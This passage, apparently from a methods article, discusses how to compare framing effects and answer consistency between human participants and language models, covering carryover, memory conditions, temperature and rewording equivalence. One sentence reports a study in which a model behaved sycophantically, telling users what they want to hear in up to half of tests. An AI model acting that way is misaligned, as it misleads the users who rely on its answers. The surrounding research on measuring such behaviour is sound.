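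People's answers to the second problem moved towards those given under the opposite frame. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report the size of this movement as regression coefficients. Converted back into percentages, with the two groups of academics combined, the coefficients give approximately the following shares choosing the gamble.

| | Outcomes described as lives saved | Outcomes described as deaths |
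|---|---|---|
| Answering this problem first | 39% | 82% |
| Answering this problem second | 59% | 61% |

The two versions' results differ by 43 points on the first problem people answer, but by only 2 points on the second. The table's diagonals show how each group's answers changed from one version to the other. People who began with lives saved went from 39% to 61%, and those who began with deaths went from 82% to 59%. These shifts of 22 and 23 points are about half the 43-point gap between separate groups.

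We would expect these averages if each participant repeated their first choice about half the time and otherwise answered afresh, but also if half the participants always repeated their first choice and the other half never did. We therefore can't tell from them how carryover was distributed. Counterbalancing, the usual remedy, doesn't recover the original effect. Averaging over both orders gives a gap of about 22 points, because the first answer influences the second in both. To measure the gap without carryover, a researcher has to use only first answers.

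The framing effect persisted at half its size, which fits Kahneman and Tversky's remark that theirs persists when the same people judge both versions. The stories also differed, so this is an imperfect test of a change in wording alone. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no detectable difference between the two stories in the size of the framing or order effects, so the change of story probably explains little of the shift.

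Telling people to think harder did not measurably reduce the framing effect or the influence of the first answer. Half of the participants were told to reflect and to consider other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This raised the median time on the first framing problem from 45 to 77 seconds. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also did not find smaller effects among philosophers who knew about framing research or claimed expertise in it, although these groups were smaller, so the comparisons had less statistical power.

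The same participants also judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone takes an action that kills one. In *Switch*, the action is diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack where one person stands, and in *Push*, it is shoving a hiker into the boxcar's path. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), ratings of *Switch* averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Ratings of *Push* hardly changed, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second.

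The two acts differ, so a person can rate them differently without contradiction. The frame here is the order in which the acts are presented, which should not affect either rating. Yet 24% of participants gave *Push* and *Switch* the same rating when *Switch* came first, compared with 45% when *Push* came first. (These percentages exclude the few who rated *Switch* as worse.) Someone who has just condemned the push may hesitate to approve of diverting the boxcar, while approving of the diversion doesn't commit anyone to approving of the push. Whatever the reason, carryover was much stronger from *Push* to *Switch* than the reverse, so a study that uses only one order could find a large effect or almost none.

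### Remembering, noticing and wanting to be consistent

At least three things could make a person's second answer depend on the first. They may remember the earlier answer and repeat it, perhaps to save effort. They may notice that the two cases are equivalent and decide that both deserve the same judgment. Or they may want to look consistent, whether or not they have reconsidered the cases.

Moral questions probably strengthen the last of these motives. People can order pasta one day and pizza the next without explaining themselves, but they may feel they have to justify changing their minds about capital punishment. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) cites research by Kreps and colleagues in which people saw leaders who abandoned a moral stance as hypocritical and less worthy of support. A participant who expects that reaction has a reason to repeat their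 first answer even if they no longer believe it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results show that carryover doesn't require identical text, since their participants read two different stories. To separate noticing the equivalence from the other causes of carryover, a researcher has to vary how easy the equivalence is to see. The experiments in *Fallible but improvable* (2026) did this. In the main one, 1,313 people judged each case in five morally equivalent pairs on a six-point scale. They then judged all the cases again in one of three ways. One group again saw the cases separately, on successive screens. Another saw the two cases of each pair together on one screen. The third also saw them together, but only after reviewing their own earlier judgments for consistency.

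In the first round, 62% of the pairs received ratings that differed by at least one point. The average difference over all pairs was about one point out of a possible five, so many of the inconsistencies must have been small.

| | Seen separately again | Seen together | Seen together, with a consistency prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |
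| Inconsistent pairs that became more inconsistent | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| Total difference over five pairs, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Total difference over five pairs, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |

The 38% is hard to interpret because it covers only pairs that were inconsistent in the first round. If ratings vary by chance, some of those pairs will match in the second round anyway, just as some matching pairs will stop matching. The totals in the last two rows include every pair, so chance variation alone would leave them about the same on average. They fell even for people who never saw the cases side by side, so merely going through the questions again made people more consistent.

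On the experiment's main measure, joint evaluation reduced each person's total inconsistency by an average of 38%, compared with 23% for repeated separate evaluation, a statistically clear difference. Making the equivalence easier to notice therefore reduced inconsistency more than repetition alone did.

The evidence on the consistency prompt is weaker. The reduction was 48% with the prompt and 38% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The prompt also did not increase the share of inconsistencies that people resolved completely. That result counts against the idea that people were just waiting for a hint from the experimenter, though it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. People who acknowledged an inconsistency were more likely to reduce it, but some left it unchanged, and others reduced an inconsistency they had never acknowledged.

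Nearly half of the inconsistent pairs remained inconsistent even when people saw both cases on one screen. Some participants may have disagreed with the experimenters that the cases were equivalent. Others may have noticed the conflict but not known which answer to give up.

### When comparison changes the verdict

People who see two wordings of the same case together can tell that both describe the same thing. This is some reason to treat the answers they give then as their real opinion, and the answers they give when they see the wordings separately as mistakes. It is less clear that this holds for two acts that really differ, because seeing them side by side may change what people pay attention to.

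In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with a total of 719 participants. They compared directly killing someone to save many others with killing someone indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save only a few. People judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated the acts separately, but the indirect killing to be worse when they rated them together.

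Landy and colleagues found the reversal both when they compared different groups and when the same people rated the acts in both ways. The within-subject result is useful for judging carryover, because those participants could have remembered their earlier ratings and kept the same order, but as a group they still reversed it.

A plausible explanation is that the number of people saved is hard to judge in isolation. Saving a few lives sounds good until one sees that the alternative saves many, whereas directly killing someone sounds bad even without a comparison. In *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels (2008) studied the related possibility that features of the task shift people's focus between moral rules and consequences.

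Landy and colleagues found two further reversals by changing the type of question. In a matching task, participants typically adjust a feature of one option until the two options seem equally good. People judged the direct killing that saved many to be the better act more often in matching than when they chose between the acts or rated them. These reversals also appeared both between groups and within the same people, and people who trusted their intuitions more were more prone to them.

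Landy and colleagues varied the method of asking, which should have made no difference. They did not give people two descriptions of one act, so their results are not flip rates for a reworded question. "Each person judged both versions" is therefore an incomplete description of a human baseline study. Answering on successive screens is a different task from seeing everything at once, and Landy and colleagues showed that this difference can change which of two acts seems worse.

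### How often people change an answer to the same question

In all these studies, some people would have changed their answers even if the second question had been identical to the first. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* provides the best direct evidence on how often this happens for moral dilemmas. In the study, 288 people judged the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one person to save others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 labelled "neither". The dilemmas came in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed, to make participants less likely to remember the stories.

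On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and those that changed moved by about two points. More seriously, 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning the person switched between favouring and opposing the act. The share that crossed ranged from 8% in a case where a surgeon could kill a patient for his or her organs to 20% in a case where a bystander could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one.

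The 14% is the closest figure here to a human repeat flip rate for moral judgment, but a yes/no question would probably give a higher rate. Another 11% of ratings moved to or from the midpoint, and a yes/no question would have forced those people to take a side both times. If half of them had switched sides, the rate would be close to 20%, not counting anyone who chose "neither" both times.

The changes were spread across many participants. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of people never crossed the midpoint, 33% did so once, and the rest did so two or more times. Excluding the least consistent participants would therefore not eliminate the problem.

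Some of these people may have changed their minds for good reasons after thinking about the dilemmas during the week, but this probably doesn't explain most of the instability. To test it, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round, and 241 people gave usable answers. Changes that rest on reasons should tend to last, but people who had changed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Tests of reflectiveness and open-mindedness predicted changes weakly or not at all. Some reasoned changes may have been missed, because self-reports are fallible and one of the tests had poor internal consistency.

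Some of the change between a person's repeated answers may be measurement error. A participant who hardly cares about an imaginary boxcar may pick a slightly different number each time without having changed any moral view. Whether the change is error matters a lot to a philosopher who wants to know if people hold stable values, but less to a researcher comparing people with a model, who subtracts the repeat flip rate whatever its source.

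The week between rounds gave people time to forget their first answers, but moods and events could also have changed their views in that time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people and kept 288, because some didn't return and others failed attention checks. The people who dropped out or were excluded may have given less stable answers than those who stayed.

Ratings of the same dilemma in the first two rounds had an average correlation of 0.66. If ratings under two frames correlate about as well, the within-subject d of 0.67 that McDonald and colleagues found is equivalent to an ordinary d of about 0.55, close to the 0.50 for separate groups. That would suggest carryover shrank the effect only a little, whereas the effect halved in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data. But a correlation between ratings made a week apart is probably too low for people who answer both versions in one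 sitting, and a higher correlation would lower the equivalent d. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's result is more direct evidence because it compares first and second answers within the same experiment.

The retest figures also change how to read the 62% in *Fallible but improvable*. About half of all ratings changed when people saw the same dilemma again after a week, so a large part of that 62% could be ordinary variation. Subtracting one figure from the other would not show how much, since the cases, scales and intervals all differ. A researcher could get a better estimate from the group in *Fallible but improvable* that saw every case separately twice. Each of those people rated both cases of a pair in both rounds, so their answers can be used to calculate how often ratings differ between equivalent cases and how often they differ for the same case.

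## Deciding what the model may remember

A researcher can't stop people from remembering their first answer, and can only guess how much of it they still remember a week later. A model's earlier answers affect a later one only if they are included in its input, so a researcher can choose to test the same model with no record of its earlier answers, with a full record of them, or with both versions of a question in the same prompt.

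| How the researcher questions the model | Closest human arrangement | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame in a fresh context | Separate groups, one frame each | The same respondent answers both frames |
| Both frames in one conversation, with earlier answers visible | One person answering both in turn | The model has a complete, word-for-word record |
| Both frames in one prompt | Joint evaluation | The model writes its answers one after the other in a single reply |
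| The same frame repeated in fresh contexts | A retest after a delay | The model remembers nothing, and nothing happens to it in between |

When a model answers each frame in a fresh context, it has no more information about the other frame than a participant in a between-subject study has. But the same model gives both answers, as in a within-subject study. No ordinary human design combines these two features, because participants would have to completely forget the first question before reading the second.

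When both frames appear in one conversation, the model can reread every word of the first exchange, whereas a person may remember only the gist. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes an attempt to make the models' memory more like people's by cutting the record available to them in a 188-trial learning task to 12, 24, 48 or 120 trials. Most models then did worse at the task, but they did not test hypotheses more systematically, as people did. The paper calls this a crude approximation of human memory. A person who forgets a trial may still remember what they concluded from it, but cutting the record removes both the trial and the conclusion from the model's memory.

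The researcher also has to decide what the record contains. In the quizzes described in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024), each prompt included the earlier questions with their correct answers, to mimic what human participants would remember. A model that had made a mistake therefore saw the right answer instead of its own. This may suit a test of learning, but the record must contain the model's own answers if the researcher wants to test carryover.

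The record also should not contain an objection, unless the study is about pressure. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly and challenged the answers in the same conversation, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming expertise. They excluded topics without definite answers, such as moral disputes. A model that changes its answer under these challenges has responded to a user's disagreement, which is different from ignoring an answer it can see.

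A model can also remember earlier trials without seeing both frames of the same case. In a validation study for *MacBehaviour* (2024), a software package for running psychology experiments on models, each conversation contained 32 trials. The package can show one version of an item in one conversation and the other version in a separate conversation. Chandramouli and Gernand's students likewise saw each scenario in only one wording.

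### How comparison changes a model's answers

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) varied what models could see. They asked models how they would feel about winning or losing amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They treat the ratings as verbal reports, not as evidence that models feel anything.

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano each completed 30 runs in each of three conditions. In the single condition, each prompt contained only one amount. In the memory condition, each prompt began with the earlier questions and the model's answers. In the joint condition, one prompt listed all 40 wins and losses, and the model replied with a list of ratings.

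Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve to the ratings, which for wins has the form

rating = β × amount^ρ.

Here β is the rating for £1, and the exponent ρ determines the curve's shape. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating, and if ρ is close to 0, the amount hardly affects the rating. The table gives the exponents for Kimi K2.5's ratings of wins and the approximate ratings from the fitted curves.

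| Condition | ρ | Winning £1 | Winning £12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.20 | 18 | 30 |
| Memory | 0.56 | 11 | 44 |
| Joint | 0.96 | 5 | 50 |

Kimi rated winning £12 1.6 times as highly as winning £1 when it saw each amount alone, 4 times as highly when it could see its earlier ratings and about 11 times as highly when it rated all the amounts together. For GPT-5 nano, the exponent for wins rose from 0.16 to 0.34 to 0.98 across the same three conditions. A second experiment, on percentage changes in share prices, produced the same order of conditions in both models.

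A larger win should get a higher rating, so different amounts of money are not frames and the experiment doesn't yield a flip rate. It shows that access to other questions and answers can change a model's response to a given amount. The experiment tested only two models in all three conditions, so it can't show how common such large changes are.

The joint condition changes what the model can compare, but it also requires the model to produce a list, which might itself encourage it to spread its ratings across the scale. In 25 of GPT-5 nano's 30 joint runs, the ratings were the amounts in pounds rounded to whole numbers, so winning £12 received 12 and losing £12 received −12. Marks and Vollberg count these as legitimate ratings, but a model that copies the amounts will produce a straight line however it would otherwise have rated them.

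The memory condition is therefore the better test of comparison. The model still answers one question at a time with one number, so the list format can't explain the rise in Kimi's exponent from 0.20 to 0.56. However, the prompts were longer than in the single condition, and no control used an equally long, irrelevant history. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge the difference in length but say it is not obvious why length alone would straighten the curve.

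*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could distinguish words they had read from words they had supplied themselves. A model completed all the steps of a trial in one turn when it had no history, but received each step in a separate turn when it had one. A difference between the two conditions could therefore come from the history or from splitting the trial into separate turns.

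Although memory made the models steadier in some respects, Marks and Vollberg found that a model's curves varied more between runs with memory than without it. For the difference between Kimi's ratings of winning and losing £1, the 95% confidence interval was nearly eight times as wide in the memory condition. That condition had fewer ratings, but this alone would have widened the interval much less. The extra variation may arise because early ratings set a standard for later ones, so small chance differences at the start persist through the run.

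Kimi's choices between gambles and sure amounts also became less orderly when it could see its earlier answers. Without this history, it took the gamble 94% of the time when the gamble's average payoff was higher than the sure amount and 10% of the time when it was lower. With the history, the figures were 74% and 26%. GPT-5 nano's choices barely changed. Researchers therefore can't assume that showing a model its earlier answers will make it more consistent.

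### Reporting what the model could see

Marks and Vollberg filled in GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural research with language models. They answered "No" to item B.5, on persistent memory, because the history in their study's memory condition came from their own prompts and not from the service.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) also answers "No" for a study in which a model wrote explanations for people to read, with memory turned off in every session. A "No" can therefore describe a model with no access to its past answers or one with a complete record of them. Item B.2, which distinguishes separate calls from an ongoing chat, doesn't separate these two cases, because all of Marks and Vollberg's calls were separate, even in the memory condition. Readers can find out what the model could see only by checking the prompts.

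The item still matters because stored notes can affect answers in ways the experimenter didn't intend. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) tested Qwen3.7-Max for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model failed 50% of the time when researchers inserted stored memories word for word, and 36% of the time when they handled the memories another way. A description of a memory condition therefore needs to include both whether the model had stored memories and how researchers presented them.

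### Why many runs are not many people

Running a model 200 times differs from testing 200 people because individual differences last. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, people who were unusually harsh the first time tended to be harsh again a week later. But an unusual answer from one fresh run of a model does not make a similar answer more likely when the same model is run again on the same prompt. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), which used models in place of the people in a user study, nevertheless describes the variation between runs as mirroring individual differences.

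This is why a pair of model answers means something different from a pair of human answers. If the model's runs are independent, a researcher can match run 17 under one frame with any run under the other, and the flip rate for an item depends only on the two probabilities of saying yes. With people, it also depends on which individuals gave which answers.

*From Prompts to Constructs* warns that treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. Whether they are too narrow depends on the claim. If a model takes the sure option in 72% of 1,000 independent runs, the standard error of about 1.4 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty about that model's answers to that prompt. But for a claim about language models in general, the 1,000 runs are a single case. More runs can't show whether another model would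 respond the same way, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that independent teams repeat the test on other model families and later versions.

Marks and Vollberg call each run an "LLM-participant", but they say their confidence intervals describe one configuration of a model, not a population of people or models. They calculate the intervals by resampling whole runs, which matters most in the memory condition because each rating there depends on earlier ones.

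Another approach is to give each run a persona, a description of the person whose answers the model should produce. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested 133 published findings on media effects this way. For each study, the researchers created as many personas as there were participants in the original sample, with the same distribution of characteristics.

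Unlike repeated runs, personas let a description stay the same while the frame changes. Suppose that half of a set of personas always take the sure option when the disease problem describes lives saved, and take it 44% of the time when it describes deaths. The other half take it 44% of the time when the problem describes lives saved, and never when it describes deaths. Overall, the sure option is chosen 72% of the time under the first wording and 22% under the second, the same shares as for a model without personas that reproduces the original results. The group gap is therefore the same, but the flip rate is 50% instead of 62%.

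The flip rate is lower because the descriptions make some runs consistently more cautious than others. This does not mean that the model has become more consistent when it answers without a persona. The personas also share one model's training and errors. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites work by Aher and colleagues in which simulated participants failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many people's errors to cancel out when their estimates are averaged. The simulated participants' errors were not independent enough to cancel. Personas may still help researchers predict how people will answer, but that is a different aim from measuring the model's own consistency.

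### Settings that change the repeat flip rate

The repeat flip rate is partly a result of how the researcher obtains each answer. Suppose a model answers in one word, without reasoning first, and says yes with probability p at temperature 1. At temperature T, it says yes with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

Lower temperatures push probabilities above 50% towards 100% and those below 50% towards 0%. Majority voting, in which a researcher asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer, has a similar effect. The table shows the results for two imaginary models. At temperature 1, the first model answers yes 72% of the time under frame A and 22% under frame B, while the other answers yes 90% and 60% of the time.

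| How the researcher obtains each answer | Flip rate, 72%/22% | Repeat flip rate, 72%/22% | Flip rate, 90%/60% | Repeat flip rate, 90%/60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, temperature 1 | 62% | 37% | 42% | 33% |
| One answer, temperature 0.5 | 81% | 18% | 31% | 23% |
| Majority of five, temperature 1 | 81% | 19% | 32% | 23% |
| One answer, temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 0, both models always give the same answer to the same prompt, but changing the frame always changes the first model's answer and never changes the second's. The excess flip rate therefore rises from 25 points to 100 for the first model and falls from 9 to 0 for the second. Lowering the temperature removes noise, but it also exaggerates the framing effect if the change of frame moves the probability of choosing an answer across 50%, and hides the effect otherwise.

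Nobody can apply these settings to people. A person's answer in a framing study is usually a single response, so comparing it with the majority of five model answers reduces chance variation only in the model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* also points out that the setting with the highest reliability may be the least representative of ordinary use. Raising the temperature can make answers vary more, as people's do, but it can also leave fewer usable ones. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* found this when it used models to repeat 14 human studies.

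Some models, like GPT-5 mini, don't let researchers lower the temperature. Marks and Vollberg requested 0.5 throughout, but the service that connected them to the models didn't report which temperature it had applied, so differences between the models could partly reflect different temperatures.

If a provider reveals the probability of each possible first token, the piece of text that begins an answer, a researcher may not need to sample. Wasson and colleagues read the models' choice probabilities this way. For a direct yes/no answer, the two probabilities are enough to calculate the flip rate and the repeat flip rate for independent draws. But a researcher who records only the more probable answer gets the temperature-0 result, with a repeat flip rate of zero. First-token probabilities are also little use when a model reasons before it answers, because its first token isn't the answer.

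These calculations require the probability of the answer, which a confidence score may not be. Li and colleagues used the geometric mean of the probabilities of five tokens, the four in "The correct answer:" and the answer itself. If the first four each have a probability of 1 and the answer has a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.87. The score can help track changes in confidence, but using it as the answer's probability would make the model look much more consistent than it is.

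### Which condition is fair

The argument for fresh contexts is that they match how people use models. Two users who describe the same medical odds in different words normally do so in separate conversations. If the wording changes the advice, one of them may get worse advice than the other, even if the model would have given the same advice had it seen both questions. This argument is weaker for services that keep notes on a user, though even these don't normally make one user's notes available in another's conversation.

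The argument for giving the model memory is that people who answer both frames usually remember something of the first. They would probably contradict themselves more often if they didn't, as the halved framing effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data suggests. If we compare them with a model that has no memory, we mistake the help they get from remembering for greater consistency.

Researchers have also given models a history to reproduce the conditions of a human experiment. *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation* (2023) argues that experiments on the effects of recent exposure work only if the model sees the earlier items and its own answers. Hiding them would remove the influence being studied. But in a framing study, that influence is carryover, which the researcher may want to exclude.

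Presenting each version in a fresh context tests whether the wording changes the answers that separate users receive. Presenting both versions in one conversation tests whether the model stays consistent with an earlier answer that is still in its context. This is closer to studies in which people answer both versions in turn. To test whether the model recognises that the two versions are equivalent, the researcher can put both in one prompt and compare the result with human joint evaluation.

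Consistent answers within a conversation are weak evidence of a stable moral view. *From Prompts to Constructs* notes that a model's earlier replies push it towards coherence, so later agreement with them may only reflect the text already in the conversation. As the conversation grows, recent text can outweigh those replies and lead the model to contradict them. Consistent answers from people are also ambiguous, since people may repeat an answer from memory or to look consistent.

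If a model has the disease problem's 72% and 22% probabilities, and copies its earlier answer nine times out of ten when that answer is in its context, its flip rate falls from 62% in fresh contexts to 6% within a conversation. The 6% is accurate for one user who asks both questions in the same conversation, but not for two users who each ask one.

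## Checking that the two versions ask the same question

Two prompts that differ by a single phrase can still give the reader different information, so a changed answer may be a sensible response to the difference. A changed answer is inconsistent only if the change of wording gives no good reason to answer differently.

### When the wording is evidence

A shop can label the same ground beef "75% lean" or "25% fat", and people rate it more favourably when the label says "lean". *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that psychologists commonly take such effects as evidence of incoherence. A common explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative explanation, that "75% lean" suggests ground beef is usually less lean than this, while "25% fat" suggests it is usually less fatty. A shopper who knows little about beef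 can therefore learn from the label how this packet compares with others, and reasonably act on that information. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, discusses such hints as "reference point information".

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that a framing effect shows irrationality only when the two frames are *information equivalent*, meaning that the speaker's choice between them supports no inference that bears on the decision. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, so that one is true whenever the other is, without being information equivalent, because the choice of wording can leak information that the sentence does not state.

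This account does not justify every framing effect. Leong (2017) describes rival explanations, in which the wording works through associations or through the order in which people search for evidence. In the second, someone who reads "lean" looks for favourable evidence before unfavourable evidence, and finds more of it overall. Neither process has anything to do with the quality of the beef. Some frames also convey little information. Respondents who know that a coin toss decided which of two dilemmas came first can infer nothing about either from the order, and a butcher who already knows how much fat ground beef usually contains learns nothing from the label.

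The wording of a moral scenario can imply a good deal beyond the event it describes. "Maria told her manager that a colleague had left early" and "Maria reported a colleague to her manager for leaving early" could describe the same event, but "reported" suggests a formal complaint. A model that judges Maria more harshly under the second wording may be responding to the consequences it suggests for the colleague.

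### What the model fills in

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) argue that changing one detail of a prompt can change much of the situation a model assumes. They write about models simulating consumers, but their argument applies to any pair of prompts sent in fresh contexts.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how price affects purchases and sends a model prompts that differ only in the price. Each prompt is blind, meaning it doesn't reveal the other prices or the existence of an experiment. It also leaves out almost everything about the shop and the shopper, so the model has to make assumptions about them, stated or not. Those assumptions come from training text, in which prices usually reflect circumstances. An expensive soft drink, for example, tends to be sold beside other expensive soft drinks. Changing the price in the prompt therefore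 also changes what the model assumes about the rest of the situation, even though the rest of the text stays the same.

In the notation of causal inference, the researcher wants P(Y | do(D)), the probability of a purchase Y when someone sets the price D independently of everything else. The model may instead estimate P(Y | D), the probability of a purchase when the price happens to be D. The same prompt can express either question, and the two questions have different answers, so no model, however capable, can answer both correctly from that prompt.

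A framing test has the same weakness. Let Y(f, u) be the answer when the wording is f and the imagined background is u. If wording A suggests background uA and wording B suggests uB, the observed change has two parts:

Y(B, uB) − Y(A, uA) = [Y(B, uA) − Y(A, uA)] + [Y(B, uB) − Y(B, uA)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the wording while the background stays the same. The second is the response to a different background, and that response may be entirely reasonable. Asking each version in a fresh context can't separate the two effects, because the model can still infer a background from the question itself.

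Gui and Toubia tested their argument on 40 supermarket products, setting each price at 11 levels from zero to twice the regular price. They first asked GPT-4o mini to fill in missing details. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date.

They then asked the model whether it would buy each product, 50 times at each price, and surveyed 1,000 people about the same products. People became less willing to buy as the price rose. The model's willingness followed an inverted U, lower at both low and high prices than in between. The curve kept this shape even without the results for a price of zero, which is an unusual case.

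The imagined background could explain the odd curve. If a very low price suggests that the milk is about to expire, shoppers have a good reason not to buy it. But Gui and Toubia asked for the missing details in separate prompts, so they did not show that those details drove the purchase decisions. They also acknowledge a design difference in the comparison with people. Each person answered 40 questions in a row, while the model answered each question independently.

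One way to reduce the problem is to state more of the background in every prompt. Describing each shopper's demographic characteristics brought the model closer to people but did not fix the curve. When Gui and Toubia also stated a competing product's price in the prompts about Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers often give little thought to such comparisons, so stating the competitor's price had led the model to give it too much weight. In another test, as Gui and Toubia expanded each shopper's description from 14 characteristics to 30, the model's error fell and then rose.

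The same trade-off arises in moral studies. Adding "nobody else was affected" to both versions of a dilemma stops the model from assuming different side effects, but it also draws attention to side effects.

Gui and Toubia prefer to address the problem by unblinding, which means telling the model how the experiment works. In their unblinded prompt, they explained that the survey drew prices at random and showed each customer only one. GPT-4o mini's average error in purchase probabilities fell from 0.532 to 0.397, and every other model they tested improved too. But the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behavior, which may explain some of the improvement.

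The change of role also makes unblinding a poor remedy in a study of the model's own consistency. People answer the two versions of the disease problem differently, so a model that correctly predicts their answers should give a different prediction for each version. Those predictions would not show that the model's own judgment is inconsistent.

### Whether people fill in the gaps too

Gui and Toubia contrast models with human participants, who exist independently of the experiment. Someone who paid $4 for coffee last week paid $4 whatever price the survey shows today. Random assignment makes such facts similar on average across the groups. But it can't equalize what participants infer from the question, because each group reads a different version.

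The beef example suggests that people do make such inferences. Gui and Toubia's participants answered questions about hypothetical purchases, so some may also have guessed that a cheap product was close to its expiry date. Their answers still followed an ordinary demand curve, which suggests that any such guesses affected their answers less than the model's.

The contrast is weaker for moral dilemmas. Participants bring their own values and experiences, but the people in the story are as imaginary to them as to the model. So a gap between human groups can also partly reflect differences in the backgrounds they imagine for those people. If people and models draw the same inferences about these backgrounds, the comparison may still be fair, although it doesn't isolate inconsistency in either. If the model draws stronger inferences, it will look less consistent than people even if the wording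 itself affects both equally.

### From tight changes to loose ones

The risk of changing the question grows with the size of the edit, though even one word can reverse the meaning.

| Change | Example | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Restated probability | "60% chance that it will" becomes "40% chance that it will not" | Yes, unless the wording hints at what the user wants |
| Surface edit | Sunny weather becomes rainy | Yes, if the detail is irrelevant |
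| Point of view | "I" becomes "the main person" | Usually, if no facts or hints change |
| Added remark | The narrator admits having reacted this way before | Not necessarily |
| Changed fact | "Wrongfully convicted" becomes "rightfully convicted" | No |

Zhang and colleagues, who studied advice on decisions with uncertain outcomes, made the most tightly controlled of these changes. An automated check confirmed that the two probabilities in each pair added up to 100%. Two annotators then reviewed all 240 scenarios to make sure that both wordings presented the same decision and neither added an evaluative cue. In the test with repeated runs, recommendations differed in 34.3% of comparisons between wordings and 7.1% of comparisons within the same wording, an excess flip rate of about 27 percentage points.

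Even these pairs could differ in what they reveal about the user. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a good adviser might take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that variation can be justified when a prompt leaves the user's preferences unclear. They also tried two ways to reduce the framing effect, which help to show whether this explanation is enough.

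In one test, replacing both wordings with a sentence that gave both probabilities reduced the share of recommendations that changed from 34.2% to 6.7%. But this made the two prompts identical, so the 6.7% is another measure of how often recommendations change when the same prompt is repeated. The result suggests that a service could avoid the effect by rewriting users' questions, but not that the models had learned to treat the two wordings alike.

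In the other, Zhang and colleagues kept the two wordings but told the models to work out both probabilities and to ignore whether the phrasing was positive or negative. Recommendations still changed in 22.8% of comparisons. These changes are hard to excuse as a response to the user's hints, since the user had asked the model not to rely on the phrasing.

Surface edits are less certain to preserve the question because someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash made these edits to the Reddit stories. Many were harmless, such as a remark about unusually warm weather. But one edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a discussion of body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Those details may well matter to the dispute, so some of the 7.5% of verdicts that changed after surface edits may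 have changed for good reason.

The changes in point of view altered much more. In one published example, the narrator's "ex" became "their partner". The rewritten stories also lost their references to Reddit, and the models received them with different instructions and verdict labels. Different instructions can themselves change verdicts. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results on 100 unedited stories, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets out the model's task, changed 22.5%.

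Both figures are close to the 24.3% for changes in point of view, so the new instructions could account for much of that effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that their rewrites can subtly change how responsible or socially distant a person seems and how prominent their intentions are. Some of these differences could justify a new verdict.

Their quality check shows how hard such problems are to detect. Two reviewers read 100 edited stories and agreed that every one preserved the core moral conflict, but they did not agree about which stories had unintended changes. One reviewer flagged 19 stories and the other flagged 8. They disagreed about 25 stories, so they must have flagged only one story in common (19 + 8 − 2 = 25), about as many as expected by chance.

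Van Nuenen and Sachdeva analysed added remarks separately because they can supply new evidence. When the narrator admitted to a pattern of similar behaviour, 12.1% of verdicts changed. A history of overreacting is arguably relevant to blame, so a model that never changed its verdict would not necessarily be better.

### When a stable answer is the mistake

If a rewording reverses the meaning, a model that gives the same answer has missed the change. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 short descriptions of moral and immoral acts. They changed a few words in each, which usually changed the meaning substantially. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded descriptions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models.

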